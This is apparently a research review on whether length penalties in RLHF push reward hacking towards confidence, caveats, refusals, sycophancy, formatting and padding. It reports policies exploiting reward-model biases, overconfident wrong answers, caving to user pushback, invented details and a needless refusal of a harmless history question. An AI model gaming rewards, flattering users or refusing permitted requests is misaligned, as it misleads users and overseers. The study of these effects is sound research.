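Lamparth and colleagues use this linear model to construct every outcome in their grid from two correlations. The correlation between length and another surface feature determines whether that feature changes when the length term is removed. The correlation between length and the quality feature determines whether quality rises or falls. If longer answers from the starting model tend to be better, removing the pressure for length lowers quality even if optimisation doesn't shift to another feature.

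However, their definition counts a change in either direction as substitution. In their main worked example of harmful substitution, the surface feature is positively correlated with length, so the policy exploits it less once length is controlled. Quality suffers because length had been correlated with quality. That is a failure, but it is hard to describe as exploitation moving from one feature to another. A test for displacement should therefore report the direction of each change as well as its size.

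### What preference data cannot settle

So far the weights have been given. A reward model has to infer them from comparisons, and correlated features make that difficult. Suppose that, in every training pair, each extra 100 tokens comes with exactly one extra bullet point. Three reward models would then fit the data equally well:

| Points per 100 tokens | Points per bullet | After deleting the length term |
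|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Nothing left to exploit |
| 1 | 1 | Still pays 1 point per bullet |
| 0 | 2 | Still pays 2 points per bullet |

For every pair, all three produce the same score gap, so they have the same Bradley-Terry loss, and more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't separate them. But the same length control removes all of the bias from one, half from another and none from the third.

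Features in real data rarely move together so exactly. In ordinary regression, a correlation of 0.6 between two features increases the uncertainty in each weight by a factor of 1.25, and a correlation of 0.95 increases it by 3.2. More data can overcome that, but only if the developer has listed and measured the relevant features. The effect of an unmeasured feature, such as how authoritative an answer sounds, can be mistaken for the effect of length in a dataset of any size.

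The stage at which the developer removes length also matters. Suppose annotators' choices reflect weights of 1 on length and 0.5 on formatting, and the two features have a correlation of 0.6. If the developer deletes the length term after fitting, formatting keeps its weight of 0.5. If the developer instead leaves length out of the fit, formatting picks up part of length's effect, and in a linear regression its weight becomes 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.1. A policy trained on that reward would shift formatting by 1.1, as far as with no control. Balancing the data so that length varies independently of formatting would avoid this.

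*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) identifies three tasks in which learning from preferences often produced the wrong reward. Irrelevant features made this error significantly more likely, and noisy preferences made it worse. Some of the learned rewards seemed very close to the true one, but policies that optimised them failed badly.

### The same problem in image classifiers

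Researchers had already seen something similar in image classification. A shortcut there is a feature that predicts the right label in the training images but is irrelevant to the task. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks and vans. They pasted each vehicle onto an urban or a country background and added an object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training images, the background and the object each matched the vehicle 95% of the time, independently of each other.

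They then tried to train away one shortcut at a time. The table shows results for a method that gives more weight to whichever labelled group of images the classifier currently handles worst. Each figure is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with accuracy on images that have the same mix of shortcuts as the training set.

| Shortcut labels used in training | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
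|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background only | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Object only | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Background labels made the classifier much more robust to misleading backgrounds, but more than doubled the loss from misleading objects. Object labels had the opposite effect. Three other methods that use labels showed the same pattern, with the loss from the unlabelled shortcut growing by a factor of 1.21 to 3.90. With both sets of labels, all four methods reduced both losses.

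The effect was common, but three of ten existing methods that don't use shortcut labels reduced both single-shortcut losses on UrbanCars, sometimes only slightly. The researchers' own method, which trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image, cut the losses to 2.1 points for backgrounds and 2.7 for objects.

Li and colleagues left the theory to later work. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers an explanation based on a linear classifier that adds up a score from each cue. A cue that matches the label with probability p has a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), so a shortcut that is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94. If the vehicle's own features are right 90% of the time, their weight is 2.20. When an urban car appears on an urban street beside a cow, the car's features add 2.20, the street adds 2.94 and the cow subtracts 2.94. The total is 2.20, and the classifier gets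 the image right. If training removes the background's contribution, the total falls to about −0.7 and the classifier gets it wrong.

The object's contribution hasn't changed in this example, but the classifier has lost a second shortcut that happened to cancel the first. A larger loss on misleading objects is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on objects more than before. When both shortcuts mislead, removing the background's contribution raises the total from about −3.7 to −0.7. In Alavi's model, accuracy on the worst group never falls when training removes another shortcut, although accuracy on other groups can fall. The last column of the table is consistent with this, since the largest loss shrinks in every row after the first.

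In simulations, Alavi found that 98.4% of the predicted losses occurred when the shortcut was randomised in every training image, but only 35% occurred when it was randomised in half of them. So whether fixing one shortcut makes results worse for another group depends on how strong the cues are and how thorough the fix is.

The comparison with language models is limited because a classifier judges the images it receives, whereas a policy writes its own answers. Even if the weight on formatting never changes, a policy with spare optimisation can keep adding formatting until its answers are unlike anything in the training data.

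### What the linear model leaves out

Many features, such as whether an answer is a refusal, don't follow a normal distribution. Suppose the starting model refuses 2% of the time and the reward gives refusals two extra points, with β equal to 1. The linear formula, Σc/β, predicts a refusal rate of about 6%, but the exact formula gives 13%. The linear formula is a good approximation for any distribution when the shifts are small, but it can badly underestimate how quickly a rare behaviour spreads.

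Rewards can also curve with length, which Lamparth and colleagues modelled by adding a term proportional to the square of length. As long as the control removed the same weight, the other features shifted further in the same directions. But the estimated weight now depended on the audit set. In one case, the audit answers averaged 1.5 standard deviations shorter than the starting model's. Extra length lowered the score among those answers, so the estimated weight was −1.4, compared with +1.0 for answers of typical length. Subtracting the negative weight added credit for length. With the same reward and starting policy, the correction estimated from typical answers lowered both the surface feature and quality, while the correction estimated from short answers raised both.

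The formula describes the endpoint of perfect training, but a real training run can only reinforce behaviour that appears in its sampled answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a direct test in which the researchers gave an AI judge one bias at a time, towards certain words, formatting, tone or self-praise, on each of two datasets. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations, but never discovered the tone bias on one dataset or the formatting bias on the other. The researchers suggest that these behaviours were too rare in those domains for the policy to find in the time available. In the other six combinations, the point at which exploitation began varied considerably. A short training run in which no other feature rises may therefore have ended before the policy found one that the judge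 rewards.

Finally, the linear model contains only the features that someone has listed, and a reward model may have other flaws. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports an experiment in which a policy found new exploits after the known ones were penalised. The researchers trained a policy, identified the ways it exploited the reward model, and wrote a penalty for each. They then trained a new reward model to prefer high-scoring answers that triggered no penalty over answers to the same prompt that triggered at least one. When they trained a policy against the new model, its reward kept rising, but its score on a separate benchmark, MindEval, rose at first and then declined. Its exploits were mostly different from the earlier ones. The experiment did not single out length, and the new exploits could have come from flaws introduced by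 retraining as well as from old flaws that the first policy had not exploited.

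## What happens to confidence, caveats and refusals when length is penalised?

In one experiment, a strong length penalty made a small model slightly more confident and, on average, much less accurate on trivia questions. In another, a policy trained with a length penalty refused a harmless question, but so did a policy trained without one. Length control can therefore leave serious faults in place, and may add new ones. Neither experiment clearly shows a policy exploiting a new feature because longer answers no longer earned more reward.

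### A charge for every token

Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train the chat model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on general requests from UltraFeedback. Skywork Llama 8B, one of the reward models in their best-of-64 comparison, scored the responses. They subtracted the length penalty described earlier, λ points for every 100 tokens, from each score.

The experiment used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs at each setting and different random seeds. At λ = 8, an answer gained four points by being 50 tokens shorter. Each run lasted 600 steps, with β at 0.02. The policy wrote four answers of at most 256 tokens each to every prompt.

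The researchers then measured several kinds of behaviour:

- **Length**, on 50 new UltraFeedback prompts with four answers each.
- **Multiple-choice accuracy**, on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The model only had to give a letter.
- **Free-form accuracy and confidence**, on 1,000 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA. The model gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the guess against the reference answer.
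- **Sycophancy**, on 500 questions where the user pushed back after the model's first answer.

To compute the calibration error in the table, the researchers sorted the trivia answers into ten bands by stated confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps. The AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer came with higher confidence than a random wrong one. Brackets give 95% intervals.

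| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
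| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Correct answers that became wrong after pushback | 65% | 58% (52–64) | 65% (59–70) | 60% (54–66) |
| All answers that changed after pushback | 72% | 67% (63–71) | 71% (67–75) | 70% (66–75) |

The penalty shortened answers and did not change multiple-choice accuracy, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have called it a success. But on TriviaQA, the λ = 8 policies were wrong more often and stated higher confidence. Their confidence also became less informative, with AUROC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Raising every probability by the same amount would not have changed the AUROC.

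Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimisation moved from length to confidence. They classify λ = 8 as harmful displacement and treat λ = 4 as an intermediate case. They attribute the damage to the penalty rather than to RLHF in general, because the λ = 0 policies matched the starting model on confidence and accuracy.

### Did the pressure move to confidence?

The rise in confidence accounts for little of the damage. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points. Lower accuracy contributed 15 of the 19 extra points, and higher confidence the other four. The higher confidence doesn't explain the lower accuracy either, since a model can assign a higher probability to the same guess. If confidence had stayed at 80% and no other off-target feature had changed, the same loss of accuracy would have counted as overcorrection.

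The fall in accuracy is also uncertain. The accuracy interval is 23 points wide at λ = 8, compared with five at λ = 0. Every policy answered 1,000 questions, so most of the extra width must come from differences between the four runs. At least one run probably scored around 30% or lower, and another around 50% or higher. The penalty may have badly damaged some policies while barely affecting others.

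The intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples the runs and the questions, which tends to understate uncertainty when there are only four runs. A conventional t-interval for four runs with about the same spread would stretch from roughly 20% to 60%, which includes the unpenalised policies' 56%. But accuracy also dipped at λ = 4, and the AUROC intervals for λ = 0 and λ = 8 don't overlap, so chance is not an especially good explanation either.

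All the clear changes occurred where the penalty made answers much shorter than the starting model's. At λ = 4, answers averaged 188 tokens, close to the starting model's 192, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were borderline or not significant. At λ = 8, answers were much shorter, so training rewarded brevity on balance. The linear model in the previous section predicts that this will raise confidence even if confidence doesn't affect the reward model's score, as long as shorter answers tend to be more confident.

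The result therefore doesn't show that the policy was exploiting the reward model's preference for confident answers. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this directly. They suggest comparing answers to the same prompt to estimate how the reward model's score changes with stated confidence when length is held fixed. Another test would train a policy on the token penalty alone. If its confidence rose just as much, the reward model's preferences would not be needed to explain the rise.

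UltraFeedback's general requests seldom call for a numerical probability, so the reward model could rarely have rewarded a high one during training. The change in stated confidence on TriviaQA probably carried over from changes in how the policy answered ordinary requests.

### Other explanations for the lost accuracy

Shorter answers might leave out useful reasoning. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues found that naive length penalties lowered performance when models were learning to reason. But TriviaQA mostly tests recall, and the prompt comes from Tian and colleagues (2023), whose original wording asks for only the guess and the probability. That leaves little reasoning to cut, unless the starting model ignored the instruction. The researchers measured length only on UltraFeedback, so we can't use the lengths of the trivia answers to check whether reasoning was cut.

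The policy may also have declined to answer more often, which Lamparth and colleagues did not measure. They consider this unlikely because the checker used reference answers and because rescaling the confidence scores could not produce the falls in accuracy and AUROC. Those arguments rule out a change only in how the policy used the probability scale, but not refusals or malformed replies, which would also fail to match the reference answer.

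On any set of answers, the calibration error must be at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. At λ = 8, however, the published figures are 0.41 for the error and 0.43 for the gap. Some replies may have been counted as wrong but left out of the calibration calculation because they lacked a usable probability. The discrepancy is small, though, and could also come from how the researchers averaged the figures.

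A more worrying possibility is that the policy learned to make things up. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit of the same reward model by Wang and colleagues, who rewrote answers to add a particular attribute without changing their length. Of 17 attributes, the reward model favoured 10 that a strong AI judge marked down, including invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. A policy could exploit off-target features like these, but nobody checked whether the GRPO policies had done so, and the audit did not cover confidence.

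### A short and unusual training run

Answers grew by only 12 tokens without the penalty. The 256-token limit left little room for more, since the starting model already averaged 192. The experiment therefore tests a length penalty on a policy that has barely begun to exploit length. The results might differ for a policy whose answers had doubled in length.

Training also stopped early. At λ = 8 each token lowered the reward by 0.08 points, and with β at 0.02 the formula for the ideal policy would make an answer about 55 times as likely as the same answer with one more token. GRPO usually divides rewards by their spread within each group of answers, which would reduce that factor. Even so, the ideal policy would shorten answers by far more than 34 tokens. The batch settings suggest that each run used only about 600 prompts, which may help explain why the runs differed so much. Longer training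 could have strengthened the effect, reversed it or uncovered other exploits.

All 12 runs used the same starting model, reward model and prompt collection. They show that token counts and multiple-choice tests can miss a serious problem, but how often length penalties cause that problem is still unknown.

### Why caveats are an easy target

Reward models already tend to dislike caveats. *One Bias After Another* measures this with answers to questions from four datasets: MMLU, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, the general-knowledge set PlausibleQA, and BigBench, a mixed collection of tasks. The researchers wrote each answer plainly or put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of it. They argue that a good reward model should rank the answers in this order:

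plain correct ≥ hedged correct ≥ hedged wrong ≥ plain wrong

The table shows the results for Skywork Llama 8B, the reward model in the GRPO experiment. Each cell gives the figure for the original model, followed by the figure after the researchers removed the direction in its internal states that distinguishes hedged answers from plain ones, as they had done for length.

| How often it preferred | GSM8K | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
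|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged correct to plain wrong | 26.5%; 68.1% | 46.3%; 73.0% | 66.8%; 81.1% | 43.0%; 66.5% |
| Hedged wrong to plain wrong | 0.7%; 60.2% | 2.4%; 47.1% | 8.3%; 76.0% | 10.0%; 55.7% |
| Plain correct to hedged correct, when it ranked the plain answers correctly | 100%; 59.9% | 99.7%; 65.4% | 98.8%; 74.3% | 93.1%; 58.6% |
| Plain correct to hedged correct, when it ranked them incorrectly | 100%; 50.8% | 98.6%; 33.7% | 87.2%; 23.1% | 91.4%; 47.3% |

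On the mathematics questions, the original model preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged correct one almost three-quarters of the time. Its preference for unhedged answers hardly depended on whether it ranked the answers correctly. After the correction, that preference was stronger when it had ranked them correctly, which is closer to how a well-informed grader should behave.

The other reward models had similar problems. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, ranging from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. In at least one exception, the Allen model preferred a hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong one 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA. The test used a single stock phrase, so it provides little evidence about more specific caveats, such as a warning that a law differs between countries.

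*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) finds a related bias in favour of high numerical confidence. The researchers took the answer pairs in RewardBench and added a system prompt explaining a confidence scale. In one test, they appended a random score from 7 to 10 to the worse answer and from 0 to 3 to the better one. The reward models then chose the worse answer substantially more often. In two other tests, the researchers compared copies of the same answer with different scores, using the better answers in one and the worse answers in the other. They conclude that reward models systematically favour high scores, whatever the quality of the answer.

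Skywork Llama 8B, the reward model in the GRPO experiment, penalises hedging phrases heavily, but its preferences between stated confidence levels partly follow its own accuracy. In another test, *One Bias After Another* appends a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and checks whether each reward model prefers higher confidence on questions that it can answer itself. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork Llama 8B, the highest of the five models, and zero for DeBERTa. This result is another reason to doubt that Skywork Llama 8B simply rewarded the policy for stating higher probabilities.

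Human raters may be one source of the bias. Lamparth and colleagues cite studies in which raters marked down expressions of uncertainty and were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn the same biases.

A length penalty deducts points for a caveat on top of whatever the reward model deducts. The stock phrase above takes about nine tokens, so at λ = 8 the penalty for it is 0.7 points. According to work by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, models tend to write more when they are unsure because they qualify and elaborate. The penalty is therefore largest for the answers where caveats are most useful.

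Confidence did not rise without a length penalty (λ = 0), despite the reward models' apparently strong bias against caveats. One explanation is that a mild reward for length offset this bias. Skywork Llama 8B did slightly favour longer answers on AlpacaEval in the best-of-64 comparison. The training may also have been too short for the bias to have an effect.

### Refusals are short

A refusal is also a form of caution, but it shortens the response. A length penalty could therefore discourage caveats while having no effect on refusals or even encouraging them.

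Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, compared several ways to stop PPO from exploiting a reward model. They favoured a method of their own, which penalises changes in how the model's final layer processes text. One of the alternatives was a length penalty that Singhal and colleagues had proposed:

reward = reward model's score + σ × (1 − length / N)

σ is a running average of the standard deviation of the rewards, and N was 250 for dialogue. An 80-token answer gains 0.68σ, a 250-token answer gains nothing, and a 400-token answer loses 0.6σ.

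Miao and colleagues used PPO to train policies based on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B, with reward models trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless comparisons. Throughout training, GPT-4 compared the policies' answers to general instructions from AlpacaFarm with those of the models before PPO. With ordinary PPO, the win rate deteriorated badly late in training. The length penalty made training more stable, but the win rate still declined towards the end. Miao and colleagues attribute the decline to patterns that length does not capture, such as excessive caution.

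The evidence offered for the role of caution is one example. When asked how serial killers got away with murder for so long in the 1970s and 1980s, the length-penalised policy declined to discuss "sensitive, inappropriate, or unethical topics". This is a harmless question about history, but the ordinary PPO policy also refused it, in an answer more than twice as long that urged the user to seek therapy and disconnect from the internet. The penalty therefore seems to have shortened the refusal rather than caused it.

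Lamparth and colleagues cite this result as a second case of optimisation pressure shifting to a feature the penalty did not target, although they note that nobody compared the refusals with those of the unpenalised policy. The example better fits a simpler explanation, that the reward model favoured refusals all along and the length penalty did not correct this. Singhal and colleagues found that a reward model for harmlessness can favour short answers even without a length penalty.

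The length penalty may have shifted exploitation towards refusals by making them more common. The refusal given under the penalty is about 70 words long, so it would earn a sizeable bonus under the formula. Testing this would require counting unnecessary refusals in both policies. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify answers that exploited the reward, but their criteria combined needless refusals with irrelevant and repetitive text. They published the results for ordinary PPO and their own method, not for the length penalty.

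Their other results suggest that the penalty helped overall. They compared their own method with ordinary and length-penalised PPO on four models and four sets of prompts. In all 16 cases, their method won less often against the length-penalised policy than against the ordinary one. For Llama 3 8B on the Harmless prompts, for example, it beat ordinary PPO 78% of the time and length-penalised PPO 52% of the time. This compares the two PPO policies only indirectly, through their results against a third method, but it is hard to reconcile with the penalty merely replacing one fault with another equally bad one.

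None of these studies reports that caveats increased under a length control. Neither training experiment counted them, and Lamparth and colleagues found that none of the 30 papers in their survey measured confidence in the trained policy's own answers. A length penalty would probably reduce caveats, since they add tokens and reward models tend to score them lower. A policy could still become more cautious if it replaced long, qualified answers with short refusals.

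### Does agreeing with the user take fewer words?

A length control might also affect sycophancy, because reward models often favour answers that agree with the user. *One Bias After Another* tests for this tendency by adding a user's suggested answer to questions that the reward model answers correctly without one. When the suggestion was wrong, Skywork Llama 8B favoured it 31% of the time. The rate was 24% for the larger Skywork Qwen model, 58% for the Allen model and 63% for DeBERTa.

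The bias toward agreeing with the user was harder to remove than the bias against hedging. On BigBench, removing an agreement direction from Skywork Llama 8B reduced its agreement with wrong suggestions from 30.5% to 17.7%. But it also reduced agreement with correct suggestions from 35.9% to 16.0% when the reward model's own choice was wrong. The reward model seems to represent harmful and helpful agreement in much the same way.

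The effect of a length penalty on sycophancy depends on whether sycophantic answers are shorter or longer than others, and the evidence on this conflicts. In the Reddit analysis from the previous section, answers that endorsed the user's actions were 109 to 140 characters shorter (95% interval). A simpler statistical model that did not adjust for the individual prompt gave a difference of 73 characters. Endorsing answers were shorter on average for six of the eight language models.

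An AI judge decided which answers counted as endorsements. It may have been more likely to label short answers as endorsements because they have less room for criticism. When the researchers instead used a verdict that each model gave in a separate query, they found no reliable link with length. That verdict agreed with the judge's label only 72% of the time, and it does not describe the text whose length they measured. Lamparth and colleagues also cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained models to sound warmer. The models became more sycophantic and gave shorter answers (734 characters compared with 877).

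Beigi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite connection, according to Lamparth and colleagues. In the reward model they studied, answers that exploited length and answers that exploited sycophancy had nearly identical internal representations. A detector trained to recognise one also recognised the other. Optimising a policy to exploit only one of these flaws made both increase. If verbosity and sycophancy rise together, removing the reward for length should reduce both.

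These findings could all be correct, because sycophancy takes several forms. Telling someone they did nothing wrong may take fewer words than explaining the other person's point of view, whereas elaborate praise or a long defence of the user's opinion adds words. A length penalty would then discourage the wordy forms and favour the brief ones.

The GRPO experiment measured another form, in which the model abandons its answer when the user pushes back. The share of correct answers that became wrong was 58% without the penalty, 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8, and Lamparth and colleagues found no significant change. They suggest that the starting model already gave way so often that the rate had little room to rise. But the starting model's rate was 65%, higher than that of the unpenalised policies, so the penalty could have raised the rate back to that level, and the strongest penalty did not.

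## Do policies turn to lists, formatting, padding and repetition?

Policies trained on learned rewards often use more bold text and lists than they did before training, and policies trained on checklists cover more points but make more mistakes. Either change could replace length as a way to raise the reward when longer answers stop scoring higher, but the experiments so far don't show that length control makes either one worse.

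Displacement is easy to confuse with two weaker findings. The first is that a person, judge or reward model prefers answers with a certain feature. The second is exploitation, where a policy uses that feature more after training against such a scorer. To show displacement, a study must find that a policy trained with a length control uses the feature more than a similar policy trained without one.

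| Feature | Do scorers prefer it? | Does training increase it? | Does length control increase it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text and lists | Most do | Yes | Unknown |
| Links, emojis and exclamation marks | Some do | Unknown | Unknown |
| Points named but not explained | Yes, with medical and dialogue checklists | Probably | One indirect test, inconclusive |
| Stock medical disclaimers | Yes, with medical checklists | Yes | Unknown |
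| Repetition | Yes, if it adds length that pays | Yes, on hard reasoning questions | Unknown |
| Restated questions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The gaps in the last column are typical of the field. None of the 30 papers that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported the evidence needed to rule out displacement.

### Which formatting scorers prefer

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted formatting features in several large collections of comparisons. The table, from the version published in 2025, gives the share of answers with each feature, first for preferred answers and then for rejected ones. Users chose the preferred answers on Chatbot Arena, and GPT-4 chose them in the other two collections.

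| Comparisons | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 7.6%; 4.5% | 38.8%; 31.7% | 0.7%; 0.6% | 1.2%; 1.1% | 192; 160 |
| AlpacaEval | 42.8%; 16.8% | 61.7%; 50.0% | 2.0%; 1.4% | 1.6%; 1.3% | 325; 239 |
| UltraFeedback | 3.2%; 2.6% | 34.5%; 27.9% | 1.1%; 1.0% | 3.2%; 2.3% | 198; 175 |

These counts can't separate the effect of formatting from that of length, because the preferred answers were also longer and so had more room for lists. Better models may also format more.

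A second test came much closer to holding length fixed. The researchers removed one formatting feature from answers that contained it and left the rest unchanged, which gave them 200 pairs of original and edited answers for each feature. A scorer that ignored formatting would choose the formatted copy half the time.

| How often the scorer chose the formatted copy | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links |
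|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% |

All five scorers preferred bold text but differed sharply on emojis, so the feature most likely to replace length depends on the scorer.

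Some preference for formatting is reasonable, since a list can make steps easier to follow. But formatting can outweigh content. In one example, GPT-4 compared two solutions to a problem about a building's shadow and chose the more rigorous one. When researchers added bold text to the other solution, GPT-4 chose that one instead.

FsfairX is also one of the two reward models that Huang and colleagues corrected for length before training policies with DPO. Their correction depended only on the number of characters, so it would have left most of this preference for bold text and lists in place. GPT-4, the judge on AlpacaEval, has the same preference, so some of the improvement in the policies' win rates could have come from formatting. To check this, one could count the bold text and lists in answers from policies trained with and without the correction.

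OffsetBias offers a hint that bias can shift from length to other features inside a reward model. It further trained FsfairX on data meant to remove several biases, including length bias. The preference for bold text weakened, but the preference for lists grew from 68.5% to 84.0%, a change unlikely to be due to chance with 200 pairs. However, because the data targeted several biases at once, the change may have nothing to do with length, and the test did not involve training a policy.

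### From a few biased comparisons to a policy's habits

A reward model can learn a strong preference for formatting from very little data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted every pair containing the format they were studying. They then added a few pairs in which the formatted answer was preferred, and trained a reward model on the result. The table shows how often it chose the formatted copy.

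| Biased pairs added | None | 0.14% | 0.35% | 0.70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 57.5% | 61.0% | 66.0% | 88.0% |
| Lists | 51.0% | 71.5% | 74.0% | 77.5% |

The largest addition in the table is only about 500 pairs, few enough that a developer who balanced the data for length could easily overlook them.

The researchers then tested whether policies would exploit these preferences. In best-of-N sampling with a reward model biased towards bold text and lists, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as N grew, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. DPO also increased both features in Llama 3 8B, even with the reward model trained without biased pairs.

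A longer test started with a model that rarely used bold text. In ordinary offline DPO, the policy learns from a single batch of its own answers. In iterative DPO, it writes new answers in each of three rounds, and the reward model ranks each new batch.

| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
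| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO by RLHFlow | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% |
| PPO by OpenRLHF | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% |

The first three trained policies used the reward model with the planted bias. The last two come from earlier projects with the same starting model but different reward models, and they also ended up with far more formatting, so the effect doesn't depend on planted data. After one round on 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did on 60,000. Iterative DPO trains on fresh answers, which let the policy keep finding and reinforcing whatever the reward model scores highly.

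None of these training runs held length fixed. The win rates in the last column are adjusted for length, but that adjustment happens at evaluation and doesn't stop a policy from writing longer answers during training. Longer answers have more room for lists, which may explain part of the increase in lists. The increase in bold text from 0.4% to 26.9% is harder to explain that way. The runs therefore show policies exploiting both features, but they don't show that controlling length shifts exploitation to them.

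A length control could even reduce formatting, because in the linear model described earlier the pressure for length also increases formatting. Whether formatting falls may depend on how researchers count it. If an answer shrinks from 400 words with eight bullet points to 200 words with six, the total falls but the number per 100 words rises from two to three. A test for displacement should report both the total and the number per 100 words.

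### Teaching a reward model to ignore formatting

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They gave the reward model two outputs, a quality score and a format score, and used the sum of the two to predict which answer annotators preferred. They added this penalty to the training loss:

| correlation of quality score with format count | − correlation of format score with format count

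The format count is the number of bold words or list items. Minimising the penalty pushes the first correlation towards zero and the second towards one, so the format score captures the annotators' preference for formatting.

Similar methods already existed for length, but formatting is harder because many answers have none. If a training batch contains no bold text, every count is zero and the correlation is undefined. The researchers therefore sorted the pairs by whether they contained the format and skipped the penalty for batches without it.

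The uncorrected reward model chose the copy with bold text 89.0% of the time and the copy with lists 92.5% of the time. Correcting for both features lowered these rates to 50.5% and 53.0%, and average accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly, from 84.5% to 85.7%. Deleting every pair with bold text or lists removed the bias just as well, but discarded 57% of the data and lowered accuracy to 78.4%.

The researchers used the corrected reward to re-rank eight existing models. The Llama models fell while Claude and GPT-4 mostly rose, so the correction changes which answers score well. Re-ranking doesn't test what a policy trained on the corrected reward would exploit next.

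### Padding in answers that should be short

When a reward favors longer answers, a policy can easily increase its reward by padding. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes policies that fill their answers with repeated statements, complex formatting and empty phrases. If length control works, it should reduce this behavior, but short answers can still contain unnecessary words.

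In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) told 14 models to be as concise as possible and asked them questions whose reference answers had at most three words. The models often padded their answers anyway, in five ways.

| Kind of padding | Question | Model's answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | What is the size of the dataset? | It is very large | 3029 |
| Repeating the question | Which genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? | Pistacia has more species | Dracula |
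| Listing several answers | What costumes are the teenagers forced to wear? | Pig, donkey, rabbit | Bunny costumes |
| Extra detail | Who ran the fastest 40-yard dash in the NFL? | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds | Jakeem Grant |
| Extra formatting | What types of activities occur? | Disappearances folklore (in quotation marks) | Alleged phenomena |

The researchers counted any answer of more than three tokens as verbose. By that strict standard, Llama 3 70B was verbose 14% of the time and GPT-4o 29%. Mistral 7B was verbose about 54% of the time, averaging its rates on the five sets of questions. (The paper gives 74%, which is higher than any of the five.)

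Verbose habits varied with the task. When Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a verbose answer that was at least partly wrong, it repeated the question 68% of the time on general-knowledge questions, while on questions about research papers it most often listed several answers (48%). Verbose answers also contained a smaller share of the reference words, by 12 percentage points on average, even though longer answers have more chances to include them.

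These results show that an instruction to be brief doesn't eliminate padding. They don't show that training caused the padding, because the researchers did not compare models before and after training. A length penalty would probably affect the five habits differently. It might reduce repetition of the question, which uses tokens and adds nothing. Listing several short guesses could persist, because it adds few tokens and may include the right answer.

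*On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) describes this kind of guessing in training. Models trained to give ranked lists of possible answers could exploit the reward by making the lists longer. The researchers therefore added a penalty that grew with list length, so that a model had to find the right answer without listing too many others.

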